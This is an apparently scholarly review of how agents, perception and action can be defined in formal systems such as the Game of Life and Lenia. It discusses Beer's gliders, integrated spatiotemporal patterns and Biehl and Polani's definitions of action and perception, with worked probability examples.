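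We also have to decide whether the glider that comes out of a collision is the same one that went in. In his 2020 study of glider origins, Beer treated gliders at successive ticks as the same one if the later glider lay wholly within the region that the earlier one could have influenced. This rule is precise and easy to apply, but someone could reasonably count a glider that reverses direction in a collision as a new one.

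Beer also considers how much of this a glider could register. A glider cannot determine its own orientation or handedness, so its "intrinsic state" is arguably just wedge or rocket. The six classes then reduce to four, because black, brown and orange all turn a wedge into a rocket, and carrying on can no longer be distinguished from turning back. However, this concerns the information available inside the glider. A reversal can still be defined from the dynamics, as a relation between the glider's course before and after, and two people who drew the axes differently would agree that it happened.

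### Perception and action in a thin sense

A natural objection is that "perception" and "action" are the wrong words here. If a thing perceives whatever changes it without destroying it, then a stone perceives the hammer that chips it. Beer admits that Maturana and Varela's use of "cognitive" is controversial, and offers "domain of interactions" as a neutral substitute. He doesn't define action, but says that an observer would interpret a glider's sequence of states as actions, such as turning left. On his account, then, action depends on the observer's interpretation. For Biehl and Polani, an action requires more than the entity's continued existence.

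Gliders also have little effect on one another. A glider departs from its ordinary cycle only if there are ON cells in at least two separate places around it, and another glider can touch it in only one place. When two gliders meet in an otherwise empty grid, either at least one disintegrates or both continue as though alone.

Beer emphasises that the glider's own state helps determine what happens to it. For example, a blue arrangement destroys a rocket but not a wedge. The glider's surroundings therefore don't wholly control it, but this doesn't distinguish it much from the stone, since the effect of a hammer also depends on whether the stone is already cracked.

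Di Paolo objects that self-production gives a system only the distinction between surviving and disintegrating. He thinks that sense-making also needs adaptivity, the capacity to regulate itself with respect to the limits of its own survival. Beer replies that a glider's encounters leave it in different states with different prospects, so its later responses depend on its past without any additional mechanism. A wedge, for instance, can survive more than three times as many arrangements as a rocket. This shows that a glider's situation can be better or worse, but not that the glider regulates anything, because an undisturbed wedge becomes a rocket at the next tick however dangerous that is.

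Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, would object to using so abstract a model at all. They hold that autopoiesis necessarily involves self-production and intrinsic instability. A glider is slightly unstable in this sense, since ON cells turn OFF without enough ON neighbours. But it consumes nothing, and in an empty, unbounded grid it would continue forever. Beer himself presents the glider as a toy model.

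### Creatures in continuous automata

Much recent work uses Lenia, a generalisation of Life in which cells can have any value from 0 to 1 and the travelling patterns look like microorganisms. *The Glider Equation for Asymptotic Lenia* (2025) gives a mathematical condition for a glider in a version of Lenia written as differential equations. This condition defines a kind of entity in terms of the dynamics, but a pattern could meet it without being an agent. According to *Flow-Lenia* (2025), Hamon and colleagues automated the search for creatures by combining gradient descent with a program that sets its own goals for exploration, and found resilient creatures with features of sensorimotor agency.

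Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, took inspiration from Beer's study and tested how four Lenia creatures respond to regions from which they receive no information. A Lenia cell grows or shrinks according to a weighted average, $U$, of the values around it. The experimenters left hidden cells out of the average:

$$U=\frac{K*\big(A\,(1-B)\big)}{K*(1-B)}.$$

$A$ is the grid of cell values, $K$ contains the weights, $*$ means taking the weighted sum around each cell, and $B$ is 1 for hidden cells and 0 for the others. Cool and colleagues placed each creature in ten environments, started it in each of 360 directions and ran it for 2,000 steps. Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to, and the fourth died when it encountered them. The researchers named the turning away agnosiophobia, or fear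 of the unknown. The most successful creature, Orbium, started to turn before the hidden region covered any of its body, because its cells respond to values some distance away.

The experimenters then hid a 3-by-3 patch at each point of each creature's body. A patch on the right flank made the creature turn left, and vice versa. The creature made large turns only when it became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The patches that caused these turns lay close to patches that killed the creature or permanently changed its form. Cool and colleagues suggest that the creatures' deeper goal is to preserve their form, and that they turn because turning helps them do that.

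The turning is clear enough, but attributing a goal to it is an interpretation. Heading change could be measured only in creatures that recovered their form, so the link between turning and preserving form comes partly from the method. Hiding cells can also change a creature's growth as well as withhold information from it. If the hidden cells are empty, leaving them out raises the average for nearby cells, so a creature that approaches at an angle grows differently on its two sides. The result could therefore be called "deflection" as accurately as "fear".

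Cool and colleagues also had to decide when a distorted creature was still the same creature. They couldn't use Beer's closure criterion because, according to Beer and colleagues, it is not clear what a process network would be in a continuous automaton. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, has been developing a theory of autopoiesis for spatially continuous automata. Cool and colleagues instead took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature. They sorted the cell values in each snapshot from highest to lowest, computed a typical list, and measured how far the most unusual snapshot departed from it. A creature had recovered once its average departure over five steps fell below that maximum, whatever had happened in between. One creature, K4s, sometimes meets a hidden region head-on, turns into an oscillating shape, and then re-emerges travelling the other way. This test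 counts it as the same creature throughout, whereas Beer's rule for gliders would count it as destroyed and replaced.

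## Integrated patterns as candidates for agents

Beer began with a pattern that Life enthusiasts already knew. In 2016, Biehl and colleagues considered a harder case, in which no one has identified the patterns beforehand. They imagined a dynamical system that closely approximates the whole biosphere, including incoming solar radiation and the radiation that escapes into space. From suitable initial conditions, this model produces the counterparts of bacteria, plants and animals. But it consists only of variables and a rule, so finding the organisms requires a criterion for distinguishing them from the rest of the system.

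### Three ways to lose a bacterium

If we knew which variables belong to a bacterium at one moment, we might hope to find it again later by following those variables.

This plan fails if the model tracks individual particles, because the bacterium keeps absorbing some molecules and expelling others as it metabolizes. After a while, the particles on our list are drifting in the water, and the bacterium is made of different ones.

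A model could instead record the concentration of each chemical at every point in space. Such a model can handle the exchange of molecules but not motility, because a fixed set of these variables describes a fixed region, and the bacterium swims out of it.

Counterfactual variation is a problem for both kinds of model. If we run the model again with the continents in slightly different places, it will presumably contain life again, but the variables that made up a bacterium in the first run may make up seawater in the second. An animal that occurs in both runs might eat an apple in one and a pear in the other, and so consist of different particles afterwards.

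We can observe metabolism and motility, but not counterfactual variation, because we have access to only one history of the real biosphere. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it. In his thesis, Biehl supports the assumption with the example of two identical aquariums that contain different fish. Nothing in the laws of physics seems to prevent either fish from being where the other one is. We don't need the assumption for a cellular automaton, because we can run it again from another initial state.

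A change of variables might also solve the tracking problem, by giving each organism a coordinate system in which it stays in place. Biehl and colleagues know of no such transformation but can't rule one out. Just renaming the cells at each step won't always work, because if one entity stays in a cell and another passes through the same cell, no renaming can keep both in place.

### Turning examples into requirements

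Biehl turns these difficulties into requirements through what he calls the non-preclusion argument. Every agent is an entity, so a definition of entities must not rule out any property that some agent has. If a green agent exists, for example, a definition on which all entities are blue must be wrong. But a definition of entities doesn't have to give every entity the properties that some agents have, since a rock can be an entity even though it doesn't swim as some agents do.

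He derives three requirements:

- Compositionality: an entity may have several parts, in space and in time.
- Degree-of-freedom traversal: an entity may occupy different variables at different times. This covers both metabolism and motility.
- Counterfactual variation: the entities may differ from one history to another, either in the values of the variables they occupy or in which variables they occupy.

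The argument is sound, but it has to start from uncontroversial agents. Biehl's examples inside formal systems are gliders, spots in simulated chemical reactions and cell-like clusters of simulated particles, and he describes these only as "life-like". He relies on their resemblance to real organisms, which seems reasonable for all three requirements. The list of requirements is also unfinished, because he hasn't yet examined birth, death, growth or replication. Finally, the argument can only rule out definitions, and a definition that counted everything as an entity would pass.

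It does rule out the perception-action loop as a general account of entities, because there the agent is the same variable, $M$, in every history. The search procedure of Krakauer and colleagues can assign different variables to the individual at each time step, so it allows for metabolism and motility. But it selects those variables using quantities such as mutual information, which are averages over all histories. The resulting division is therefore the same in every history and doesn't allow for counterfactual variation.

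### Patterns instead of variables

Biehl and colleagues therefore represent entities by spatiotemporal patterns. A pattern $x_A$ consists of a set $A$ of variables, from any places and times, with a particular value for each. It occurs in a history if the variables in $A$ have those values in that history. A glider over its whole lifetime is a pattern of this kind, and it can occur in some histories and not in others.

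This solves the tracking problem but complicates the definition of action. A pattern includes its values for its entire lifetime, so the animal that eats the apple and the animal that eats the pear are two different patterns. Philosophers would recognise this as a version of perdurantism, the view that things have parts in time just as they have parts in space. Because the framework contains no single animal that ate one fruit and could have eaten the other, a definition of action has to compare different patterns, as Biehl and Polani go on to do.

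There are also far too many patterns. Two bits observed at three time steps give six variables. A pattern can fix each variable at 0, fix it at 1 or leave it open, so there are $3^6=729$ patterns. Most patterns in a larger system combine unrelated pieces, such as half a glider and half of a distant block. Some philosophers hold that any collection of things makes up a further thing, but that view doesn't help us identify organisms such as bacteria.

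### Measuring integration

Biehl and colleagues propose the criterion that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. An arm without a body is much rarer than an arm with one, so finding an arm makes a body more likely, but it makes a nearby rock hardly any more likely. The criterion also applies across time, because an organism at one moment makes an organism nearby at the next moment more probable.

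To make this precise, take a pattern $x_O$ and a partition $\pi$, which is a way of dividing its variables into separate parts. The specific local integration of the pattern with respect to that partition is

$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_O)=\log_2\frac{p(x_O)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)},$$

where $x_b$ is the part of the pattern on the variables in $b$. The numerator is the probability of the whole pattern. The denominator is the probability it would have if its parts were independent. The result is zero for independent parts and positive if the whole is more common than independence would predict.

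Specific local integration can also be negative, as when the presence of one part makes the other less likely. Suppose two parts occur together a third of the time, the first occurs alone another third, and the second occurs alone the remaining third. Each part then has probability 2/3, so if they were independent, the whole would have probability 4/9. Its actual probability is only 1/3, so its specific local integration is $\log_2(3/4)$, or about −0.4 bits.

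Complete local integration is the lowest value that any partition gives:

$$\iota(x_O)=\min_{\pi}\,\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_O),$$

leaving out the trivial partition that keeps the pattern whole. A pattern counts as an entity if $\iota(x_O)>0$. Biehl and colleagues use the minimum because an average could be positive even though the pattern falls apart along one particular line. Half a glider and a distant block, for instance, may each hold together well, but the split between them should disqualify the pair. Splits into two parts are not enough, because a pattern can pass all of those and still be no more probable than three independent pieces.

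*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) works out which patterns have the highest specific local integration. For a pattern of probability $q$ divided into $n$ parts, the value is at most $-(n-1)\log_2 q$, and it reaches this limit exactly when no part ever occurs without the whole. Soap bubbles come close to meeting this condition, since half a bubble exists for only a split second. But the limit rises as $q$ falls, so rare patterns can score higher than common ones that hold together equally well.

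Unlike Beer's criterion for a glider, this one doesn't require an arrangement to recur or an entity's later stages to resemble its earlier ones, so we don't have to decide how much disruption the entity can survive. When two gliders collide and one emerges, we could in principle use the measure to tell whether one absorbed the other or both were replaced by something new. Biehl and colleagues have not shown that this works for actual gliders.

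### Two bits that never change

The simplest worked example has two independent bits, observed at three time steps. Each bit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then keeps its value. The four possible histories each have probability 1/4.

Consider the pattern "the first bit is 0 at all three steps". It has probability 1/2. Each of its parts also has probability 1/2, because if the bit is 0 once it is always 0. Dividing it into $n$ parts therefore gives

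$$\log_2\frac{1/2}{(1/2)^n}=n-1\ \text{bits}.$$

The minimum is at $n=2$, so the pattern has a complete local integration of 1 bit. The same calculation also gives 1 bit for a pattern covering any two of the three steps. Each bit therefore has four integrated patterns in a given history, one covering all three steps and three covering two of them, so the pair has eight.

No integrated pattern includes both bits, which is the right result because the bits are independent. The complete history has probability 1/4. Separating the two bits gives parts with probability 1/2 each, and their product is also 1/4, so the score is $\log_2 1=0$ and the complete history is not an integrated pattern.

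Biehl and colleagues also added noise. At each step, the pair of bits stays as it is with probability 0.97 and jumps to each of the other three joint states with probability 0.01. In a history without jumps, the original eight patterns remain, and those covering two successive steps of one bit now score about 0.97 bits. New entities also appear, some of which include both bits or switch from one bit to the other. They are much weaker, with scores as low as 0.014 bits, but show that an integrated pattern can occupy different variables at different times. They also differ from history to history. The measure therefore allows everything the three requirements call for, at least in this small system.

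### Telling a history in separate pieces

The main theorem in the 2017 paper, the disintegration theorem, connects the entities in a history to partitions of the whole history. Suppose we calculate the specific local integration of one complete history for every possible partition, and discard any partition for which some finer one scores as low or lower. Then every part of the remaining partitions is either a single variable or an integrated pattern. Conversely, every integrated pattern in the history is a part of at least one remaining partition.

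In coding theory, the ideal codeword for an event of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits long, so each history of the two constant bits needs 2 bits. If we encode the two bits separately, we need 1 bit for each, which is still 2 bits in total. If we encode all six variables separately, we need 6 bits. The extra 4 bits are the specific local integration of the history with respect to that partition. An integrated pattern is one whose codeword gets longer however we split it up.

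The partitions with the lowest score therefore give the shortest description of a history as a set of unrelated pieces, and the finest of them use as many pieces as possible. Biehl and colleagues speculate that people may have divided their own history in a similar way, because what happened matters more to them than what might have happened, and because separate pieces are easier to learn about.

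This idea is attractive, but it doesn't yet justify the criterion. Mutual information has a well-known justification of this kind, since engineers use its maximum to work out how much data a channel can carry. Biehl and colleagues know of no comparable problem to which integrated patterns are the best solution. They acknowledge that, without one, the patterns may be artefacts of a badly conceived approach. The theorem shows that two ways of picking out entities agree, but both are built from the same ratio of probabilities.

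### The Game of Life on sixteen cells

The 2016 paper contains three experiments on a 4-by-4 Game of Life grid whose opposite edges join up. Biehl and colleagues made all initial states equally likely and looked only at steps 8, 9 and 10, to avoid most of the short-lived patterns at the start. They scored patterns using only the finest partition, in which each cell at each step is a separate part, and did not calculate complete local integration. A positive score for this partition is necessary for a pattern to be integrated but not sufficient, because its score for another partition may not be positive.

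In the first experiment, they scored the whole grid over the three steps. A blank grid scored 4.9, and the two highest-scoring histories scored 81.9 and 85.4.

For the second example, Biehl and colleagues chose a history in which something appears to move. They searched all $120^3$ (1,728,000) patterns that fix 14 of the 16 cells at each step. The whole grid scored 55.0, the best of these patterns 54.4 and the worst 32.5. Both the best and the worst left out different cells at different steps. They concluded that patterns with high scores can follow a moving structure.

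In the third experiment, the researchers shifted the initial state down by one cell. The cells that had made up the best pattern now scored only 39.8, but the score returned to 54.4 when the researchers shifted the selected cells as well. They took this as evidence that the measure can handle counterfactual variation.

The return to 54.4 was guaranteed, as they expected. Every cell follows the same rule, the grid has no edges and all initial states are equally likely, so moving everything down by one cell can't change any probability.

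The same symmetry suggests a less interesting explanation of the other scores. Every cell has the same probability of being ON at a given step, so for the finest partition, a pattern's score depends only on the probability of the whole pattern and on how many ON and OFF cells it includes at each step. The arrangement of the cells affects the score only through the probability of the whole pattern.

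Suppose a cell is ON with a probability of about 7.4 per cent at each of the three steps, and suppose the cells that a pattern keeps are still enough to identify the history. Leaving out an ON cell then lowers the score by about 3.75 bits, and leaving out an OFF cell lowers it by about 0.11. Starting from 55.0, we can compare this with the reported scores:

| Cells left out over three steps | Expected score | Reported score |
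|---|---|---|
| Six OFF | 54.3 | 54.4 (best pattern) |
| Six ON | 32.5 | 32.5 (worst pattern) |
| Four ON, two OFF | 39.8 | 39.8 (same cells after the shift) |

The differences are within rounding. A single assumed probability fits all three scores, though this doesn't prove that the patterns left out exactly these cells. The best pattern probably followed the moving structure simply because it kept the ON cells, which are rare. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that counting the ON cells would also separate the blank grid from the livelier ones, but reply that their method didn't need to be told which colour to count. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that the method detects what holds a structure together.

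They call the results inconclusive for the structures that matter to agents. They had hoped to find familiar patterns such as the blinker, but the grid was so small that any two cells had at most one cell between them, so all the cells depended strongly on one another. In 2017 they said the tests used a crude approximation to the full measure.

### What the measure has to be given

Any observer who calculates complete local integration from the same probabilities will find the same entities. But those probabilities depend partly on the initial distribution.

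The two constant bits show how much this matters. Take the history in which both bits are always 0, and keep the rule that neither ever changes. Only the initial distribution varies:

| Possible initial states | Integrated patterns in the all-zero history |
|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10 and 11, equally likely | 8 |
| 00 and 11, equally likely | 57 |
| 00 only | 0 |

In the second case the bits always agree, so any part of the history makes every other part more probable. Every pattern of two or more variables is therefore integrated, and the two bits form a single entity even though neither influences the other. In the last case every value is certain, so no part of the history can make another part more probable.

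A defender could let the dynamics determine the distribution. The noisy version of the chain approaches the uniform distribution wherever it starts, which is a reason to use that distribution there. But the noiseless version leaves every distribution unchanged, so its dynamics don't single one out. The Game of Life doesn't single one out either, since a grid that is certain to be blank stays blank and its distribution never changes. Giving all initial states equal probability is a natural way to explore a system, but it remains the investigator's choice.

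The measure also needs a list of variables. If we call the constant bits $a$ and $b$, we can also describe the system by $a$ and $c=a\oplus b$, using the XOR operation from the earlier example. Both $a$ and $c$ are constant, independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so this description also has eight integrated patterns per history, but not the same eight. "The second bit is always 1" was an entity in the old description. In the new one it becomes "$a$ and $c$ always differ", which isn't a pattern, because a pattern has to give each of its variables a definite value. Biehl and colleagues prove that every system larger than a single bit has sets of histories that no pattern captures. They use this to explain why patterns deserve study in their own right. It also means that the choice of variables determines which things can be candidates for agents.

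Calculating whether a pattern is an entity does not require a structure in space and time. The 2017 definitions apply to any finite set of random variables with a joint distribution, and the formula does not use information about which cells are neighbours or which time steps come first. We do need that information to say that an entity moves or persists.

### Too many entities

Rocks, crystals and soap bubbles may all qualify as integrated patterns, though none of them is an agent. Biehl and colleagues intend the class to include every persistent object, so that they can then use definitions of perception, action and goals to pick out the agents. They expect organisms to be more strongly integrated across space than rocks, because a rock can lose half its volume and still be a rock, while half a bacterium is rarely found. But the criterion requires only a positive score, so weaker integration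 doesn't by itself exclude rocks.

A more serious difficulty is that one thing can yield several entities. A single bit that stays constant for three steps gives four overlapping patterns, and the criterion doesn't distinguish the pattern covering all three steps as the real entity and the others as its parts. These patterns don't look like a hierarchy such as an animal and its cells, where overlap could sometimes be welcome because all of them are plausible entities. Counting agents would require knowing which patterns to count.

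One of the four patterns fixes the bit at the first and third steps and leaves out the second. Biehl reasonably finds such gaps counter-intuitive. In a Markov chain the first step can influence the third only through the second, so this entity omits the link between its parts. He wonders whether his examples are simply too small, but size can't be the whole explanation, because adding a million unrelated variables to the chain wouldn't change any of the probabilities in this calculation. The gap arises because the measure depends on how probable the parts are together, not on how one causes another.

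Biehl suggests resolving the overlaps by keeping only the partition with the lowest score for each history. This works very well in the two-bit example. The finest partition with a score of zero separates the first bit from the second, which gives exactly two entities, each covering all three steps. The six shorter patterns disappear, including those with gaps. However, a single partition can't contain both an animal and its cells, and in other systems several partitions may tie for the lowest score.

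These ideas have not yet helped anyone find a glider, because the number of partitions grows too quickly. Six variables have 203 partitions, ten have 115,975 and twenty have more than 51 trillion. By Beer's count, a glider has 22 cells at each tick, so three ticks involve 66 variables. Biehl and colleagues estimate that storing the probabilities for three steps of a 7-by-7 Game of Life grid would naively take about $10^{30}$ petabytes. That figure allows for $2^{147}$ conceivable histories, although Life's rule permits only $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion. Storing the probabilities more efficiently would not reduce the number of partitions. As of 2017, Biehl and colleagues could not say whether a block, a blinker or a glider is an integrated pattern, and they thought mathematical proof was more likely than calculation to settle such questions.

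## Action and perception defined for patterns

A spatiotemporal pattern is fixed for its whole lifetime, so Biehl and Polani define its actions and perceptions by comparing it with patterns that could have occurred instead. Their definitions apply to any entity-set, such as integrated patterns or gliders with Beer's boundary.

### What nobody inside the system could predict

In a Markov chain the transition rule covers every event, so Biehl and Polani cannot define an action as something an agent makes happen. They ask instead which events people call actions. Such events tend to occur in a bounded region, such as an animal's body, whose workings an observer can't see or doesn't understand. For example, people once attributed lightning to Zeus but now have a physical explanation. Biehl suspects that if we could follow every detail of a brain, its activity would look to us like an apple falling.

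This suggests that whether an event is an action depends on what the observer knows. In *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, Biehl and Polani (2015) define an apparent action as occurring when an observer makes the same observation twice, with the same memory state both times, and something different follows. Suppose an observer with no memory sees only the height of a thrown ball. The ball passes the same height on the way up and down, so this observer sees an apparent action. An observer who remembers the ball's previous position can predict its path and sees none.

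The 2017 definition removes the dependence on a particular observer by requiring that no observer inside the system could predict the event. An entity $x$ acts at time $t$ if there is another entity $y$ that meets four conditions:

1. $y$ occurs in a different history, which has a positive probability.
2. At time $t$, $x$ and $y$ occupy the same variables.
3. At time $t$, every other variable has the same value in both histories.
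4. At time $t+1$, $x$ and $y$ differ.

Biehl and Polani call $y$ a co-action entity. The variables outside $x$ at time $t$ are the environment of $x$. The conditions are symmetric, so $y$ also acts in its own history.

Any observer inside the system but outside the entity is part of the environment, and so is the observer's memory. Since the environment is identical in the two histories, the observer is in the same state in both and can't tell which entity is present. An observer who could once tell them apart must have lost every trace of the difference. The argument applies to all such observers, so Biehl and Polani don't need to define "observer".

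In *Agency in Physics* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli also connects agency with missing information, but makes it relative to a description. He defines an agent as a system whose physical links a given description ignores. Someone who studies the Moon's surface can treat a meteorite as an external agent, but it would not be an agent in a description that included its orbit. Under Biehl and Polani's definition, actions don't depend on what anyone chooses to ignore, because the environment doesn't contain the information needed to predict them.

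### A glider that acts

We can test the definition in the Game of Life by taking gliders as the entities, each with the twenty-two cells that Beer assigns to it. The following two gliders occupy the same twenty-two cells at time $t$. The drawing shows only the cells near the middle, and the rest of the grid is empty in both histories.

```
            time t      time t+1

glider 1    . . .       . . .
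            # . #       . . #
            . # #       # . #
            . # .       . # #

glider 2    . . .       . # .
            # # #       . # #
            . . #       # . #
            . # .       . . .
```

They differ in only two cells at time $t$, but glider 1 travels down and to the right while glider 2 travels up and to the right. All four conditions hold, so both gliders act. Every rocket shares its cells with a wedge in this way, so a glider in an otherwise empty grid acts at every tick.

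Life's rule is deterministic, so an outside observer who sees the whole grid could predict both gliders perfectly. Their futures differ because of the two cells inside them. This explanation is a good substitute for the idea that an agent makes its actions happen, because it traces the difference to the entity without breaking the rule.

Biehl and Polani also allow a stricter version, in which the two entities must share their variables and surroundings for several steps before the action. With even one extra step, the gliders in the empty grid no longer act, because they came from different places. The original version fits the argument about observers better, since anything an observer remembers must be part of the present environment. But researchers who use the stricter version to compare systems have to choose a number of steps, and in this example whether any actions exist depends on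 that choice.

The gliders occupy different cells at $t+1$, which makes this an extent action. In a value action, the two entities occupy the same variables at $t+1$, but those variables have different values. A value action need not affect the environment, then or later. Biehl and Polani leave open whether agents capable of extent actions have any advantage over agents capable only of value actions.

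### How a pattern perceives

Biehl and Polani define perception as every effect of the environment on an entity, and do not distinguish between perception, experience and sensory input. They again compare the entity with alternatives, but this time the alternatives must share its past.

To find what $x$ perceives at time $t$, we collect every entity that is identical to $x$ up to and including time $t$ and still exists at $t+1$. These are its co-perception entities. We then group them by what they are like at $t+1$, and call each group a branch. For each environment $e$, we calculate how probable each branch $b$ is:

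$$P(b\mid e)=\frac{\sum_{y\in b}p(y_{>t}\mid e,x_{\le t})}{\sum_{\text{all }y}p(y_{>t}\mid e,x_{\le t})}.$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the shared past and $y_{>t}$ is the entire future of a co-perception entity. Two environments count as the same perception if every branch has the same probability in both.

We have to divide by the total because the shared past may not continue as an entity. If the total is zero for some environment, the formula gives no probabilities, and Biehl and Polani leave that environment out. So a glider doesn't perceive the surroundings that destroy it, just as Beer's cognitive domain includes only encounters that a glider survives. Biehl acknowledges that requiring an environment to be compatible with an entity's whole future seems strange from a causal perspective. He replies that the perception-action loop makes the same assumption without stating it, because its agent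 always has a next state.

### The noisy two-bit chain

Biehl works out an example in the noisy two-bit chain, whose joint state stays the same with probability 0.97 and changes to each of the other three with probability 0.01. The entity $x$ is an integrated pattern that moves between the bits:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity $x$ | second bit 1 | first bit 0 | first bit 0, second bit 1 |
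| Alternative $y$ | second bit 1 | first bit 1 | first bit 1, second bit 1 |

The two entities are identical at step 0 and differ at step 1, so they belong to different branches. The environment at step 0 is the first bit, the only variable at that step that neither entity includes.

Suppose the first bit is 0, so that the joint state is 01. For $x$ to occur, the state at step 1 must be 01 or 00, and the state at step 2 must be 01. The probability is

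$$0.97\times0.97+0.01\times0.01=0.9410.$$

For $y$ to occur, the state at step 1 must be 11 or 10, and the state at step 2 must be 11. This has probability

$$0.01\times0.97+0.01\times0.01=0.0098.$$

The two add up to 0.9508. Dividing by this total gives 4705/4754 for $x$ and 49/4754 for $y$. If the first bit is 1 instead, the same calculation gives the same numbers the other way round:

| First bit at step 0 | Branch of $x$ | Branch of $y$ |
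|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4705/4754 (about 0.990) | 49/4754 (about 0.010) |
| 1 | 49/4754 (about 0.010) | 4705/4754 (about 0.990) |

The two environments give different probabilities, so $x$ has two possible perceptions at step 0: "the first bit is 0" and "the first bit is 1".

It is less clear that this counts as perception. In this chain, each bit keeps its value with probability 0.98 regardless of the other bit's value, so an entity-set of all possible histories of the second bit would contain no perception of the first. The first bit matters to $x$ only because $x$ is about to move onto it. Swimming animals move into the water in front of them, so this kind of influence shouldn't be ruled out, but it differs from a signal reaching a sensor.

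The example also shows that later events affect the result. The probability that the first bit is 0 at step 1, given that the state was 01, is 0.98, but the branch probability is about 0.990 because it also depends on step 2. Biehl groups entities by their next step so that perception at $t$ ignores differences that appear only later, but the formula still uses the probabilities of whole futures. Two environments that have the same effect on the next step could therefore count as different perceptions because they differ in how they affect which entities last longer.

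### Entities that share a past

The branch probabilities make sense only if at most one branch can occur in any history. Suppose a cell divides, and the entity-set contains both "the mother cell followed by the left daughter" and "the mother cell followed by the right daughter". These two entities have the same past, and both occur. If the division is certain, each future has probability 1, so their probabilities add up to 2.

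Biehl and Polani rule out such cases with a condition called non-interpenetration. If two entities are identical up to some time and then differ, they must never occur in the same history. The dividing cell would meet the condition if it counted as one entity that splits in space, as Biehl prefers. He also considers a stronger condition, under which no two entities that overlap at all can occur together. This is plausible for solid objects, but it would prevent an animal and its cells from both counting as entities.

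Integrated patterns violate even the weaker condition. In the noisy chain, let $z$ be the same as $y$ except that it also requires the second bit to be 1 at step 1. Whenever $z$ occurs, which has probability 4753/20000 (about 0.24), $y$ occurs too. The two can't share a branch, because they differ at step 1, and they can't be in separate branches, because they can occur together.

One can still calculate perceptions by choosing a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, which is why the example above compared $x$ only with $y$. If we compare $x$ with $z$ instead, the probabilities when the first bit is 0 are 9410/9507 and 97/9507. The perceptions are the same because both choices distinguish a 0 from a 1, but only one bit was available to perceive. Biehl expects different choices to lead to different perceptions in general. He considers this undesirable because he wants every notion to depend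 only on the Markov chain, not on a choice made by the person doing the calculation.

Biehl suggests keeping only the partition with the lowest score for each history. This might solve the problem, since the parts of a single partition don't overlap. However, a pattern selected in one history may also occur in another, where it could overlap with the patterns selected there. The suggestion would therefore also need a rule that a pattern counts as an entity only in the histories where it is selected.

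### Back to the perception-action loop

The perception-action loop also has an entity-set, which consists of all possible histories of the agent process $M$. These entities always occupy the same variables, so they satisfy non-interpenetration and can perform only value actions.

Biehl and Polani prove that some entity acts at time $t$ exactly when $H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t)>0$, which is the one-step test for non-heteronomy. If an entity acts, some environment state $e_t$ is compatible with two different next states of the agent, so uncertainty remains given $e_t$. Conversely, if uncertainty remains given some $e_t$, at least two next states are possible, and the histories containing them are co-action entities. With $n$ possible next states, the uncertainty for that $e_t$ is at most $\log_2 n$ bits.

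This differs from the usual meaning of "action" in the loop, which is a group of memory states that have the same effect on the environment. Entity action concerns the agent's own next state and doesn't require an effect on anything else. For example, a clock sealed in a box performs entity actions if nothing outside the box reveals the time, even though it doesn't affect its surroundings.

Entity perception is closer to the familiar notion. Biehl and Polani say that it reduces to the sensor partition, but the sensor partition groups environment states that have the same effect whatever the agent's memory state is, whereas entity perception considers one past and therefore one memory state. The earlier example of a heater that switches on below 18 degrees and off above 22 shows the difference. When the heater is off, it can distinguish only temperatures below 18 from all others, and when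 it is on, only temperatures above 22 from all others. It has two perceptions in each case, and combining the two divisions gives the three sensor values of the original definition.

### Acting by staying the same

Under the definition of action, even some very inactive things act. In the chain of two constant bits, the entity "the first bit is 0 at all three steps" has the co-action entity "the first bit is 1 at all three steps". The second bit can have the same value in both histories, so it gives no information about the first. The first bit therefore acts at every step that has a successor, although it never changes. It perceives nothing, because its past completely determines its future.

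Biehl doesn't find this surprising, since the bit determines itself and is independent of everything else. He calls the definition "deliberately weak" and expects most of the selection to come from the entity-set. But the constant bit is an integrated pattern, so the entity-set he proposes doesn't exclude it.

The definition also doesn't capture the ordinary difference between living things and other active things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, ants building a nest act in a sense that a fire burning a log does not. If a flame counts as an entity, it will usually pass Biehl and Polani's test, because the log and the surrounding air rarely determine exactly what the flame does next.

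The definition excludes some behaviour that we would normally call action. For example, when the robot follows its plan on a whiteboard, its moves aren't actions because the environment determines them. Erasing the whiteboard could turn the same moves into actions. A defender could accept this result, since Biehl and Polani allow that a predictable event may still be an action for an observer who can't predict it. But then their definition identifies only the events that are actions for every observer, and we still need an observer to explain why the robot with the whiteboard seems to act.

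Actions also depend on which histories are possible. If the two constant bits can start only as 00 or 11, the first bit can always be inferred from the second, so the first bit by itself no longer acts. Only the initial distribution, which the investigator chooses, has changed, and the transition rule is the same.

Biehl argues that events in other histories matter to anything that models its surroundings, even if we only ever experience one history. If two continuations are compatible with everything in the environment, a good model has to account for both.

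### Noise

Randomness causes a more serious difficulty. A process that tosses a fresh coin at every step passes the test for non-heteronomy, so in the perception-action loop it also counts as acting at every step. Even an event that an observer could predict correctly 99 times out of 100 counts as an action if the alternative is possible.

Biehl and Polani agree that random events shouldn't count as the actions of agents. They expect a good entity-set to exclude completely independent events, and the set of integrated patterns does so in the simplest case. A series of independent coin tosses has a complete local integration of zero, so it isn't an entity.

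But noise can also occur inside an integrated pattern. In the noisy two-bit chain, Biehl found two entities that are identical at the first step, in identical environments, and then continue on different bits. They meet all the conditions for an extent action. Since the whole system starts in the same state in both histories, nothing inside either entity can explain the difference, and Biehl attributes it to the noise.

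Biehl considers four responses and finds problems with all of them. One could require an entity's present state to help determine its next state, but if actions themselves connect one step to the next, it is less clear why we need a separate definition of entities. The definition of integrated patterns might be too weak, although this would surprise him because it tests every possible partition. The result might be correct and merely unintuitive, perhaps because integration depends on the whole history. Or a future definition of goals might exclude the entity from being an agent, in which case its random step could still count as an action.

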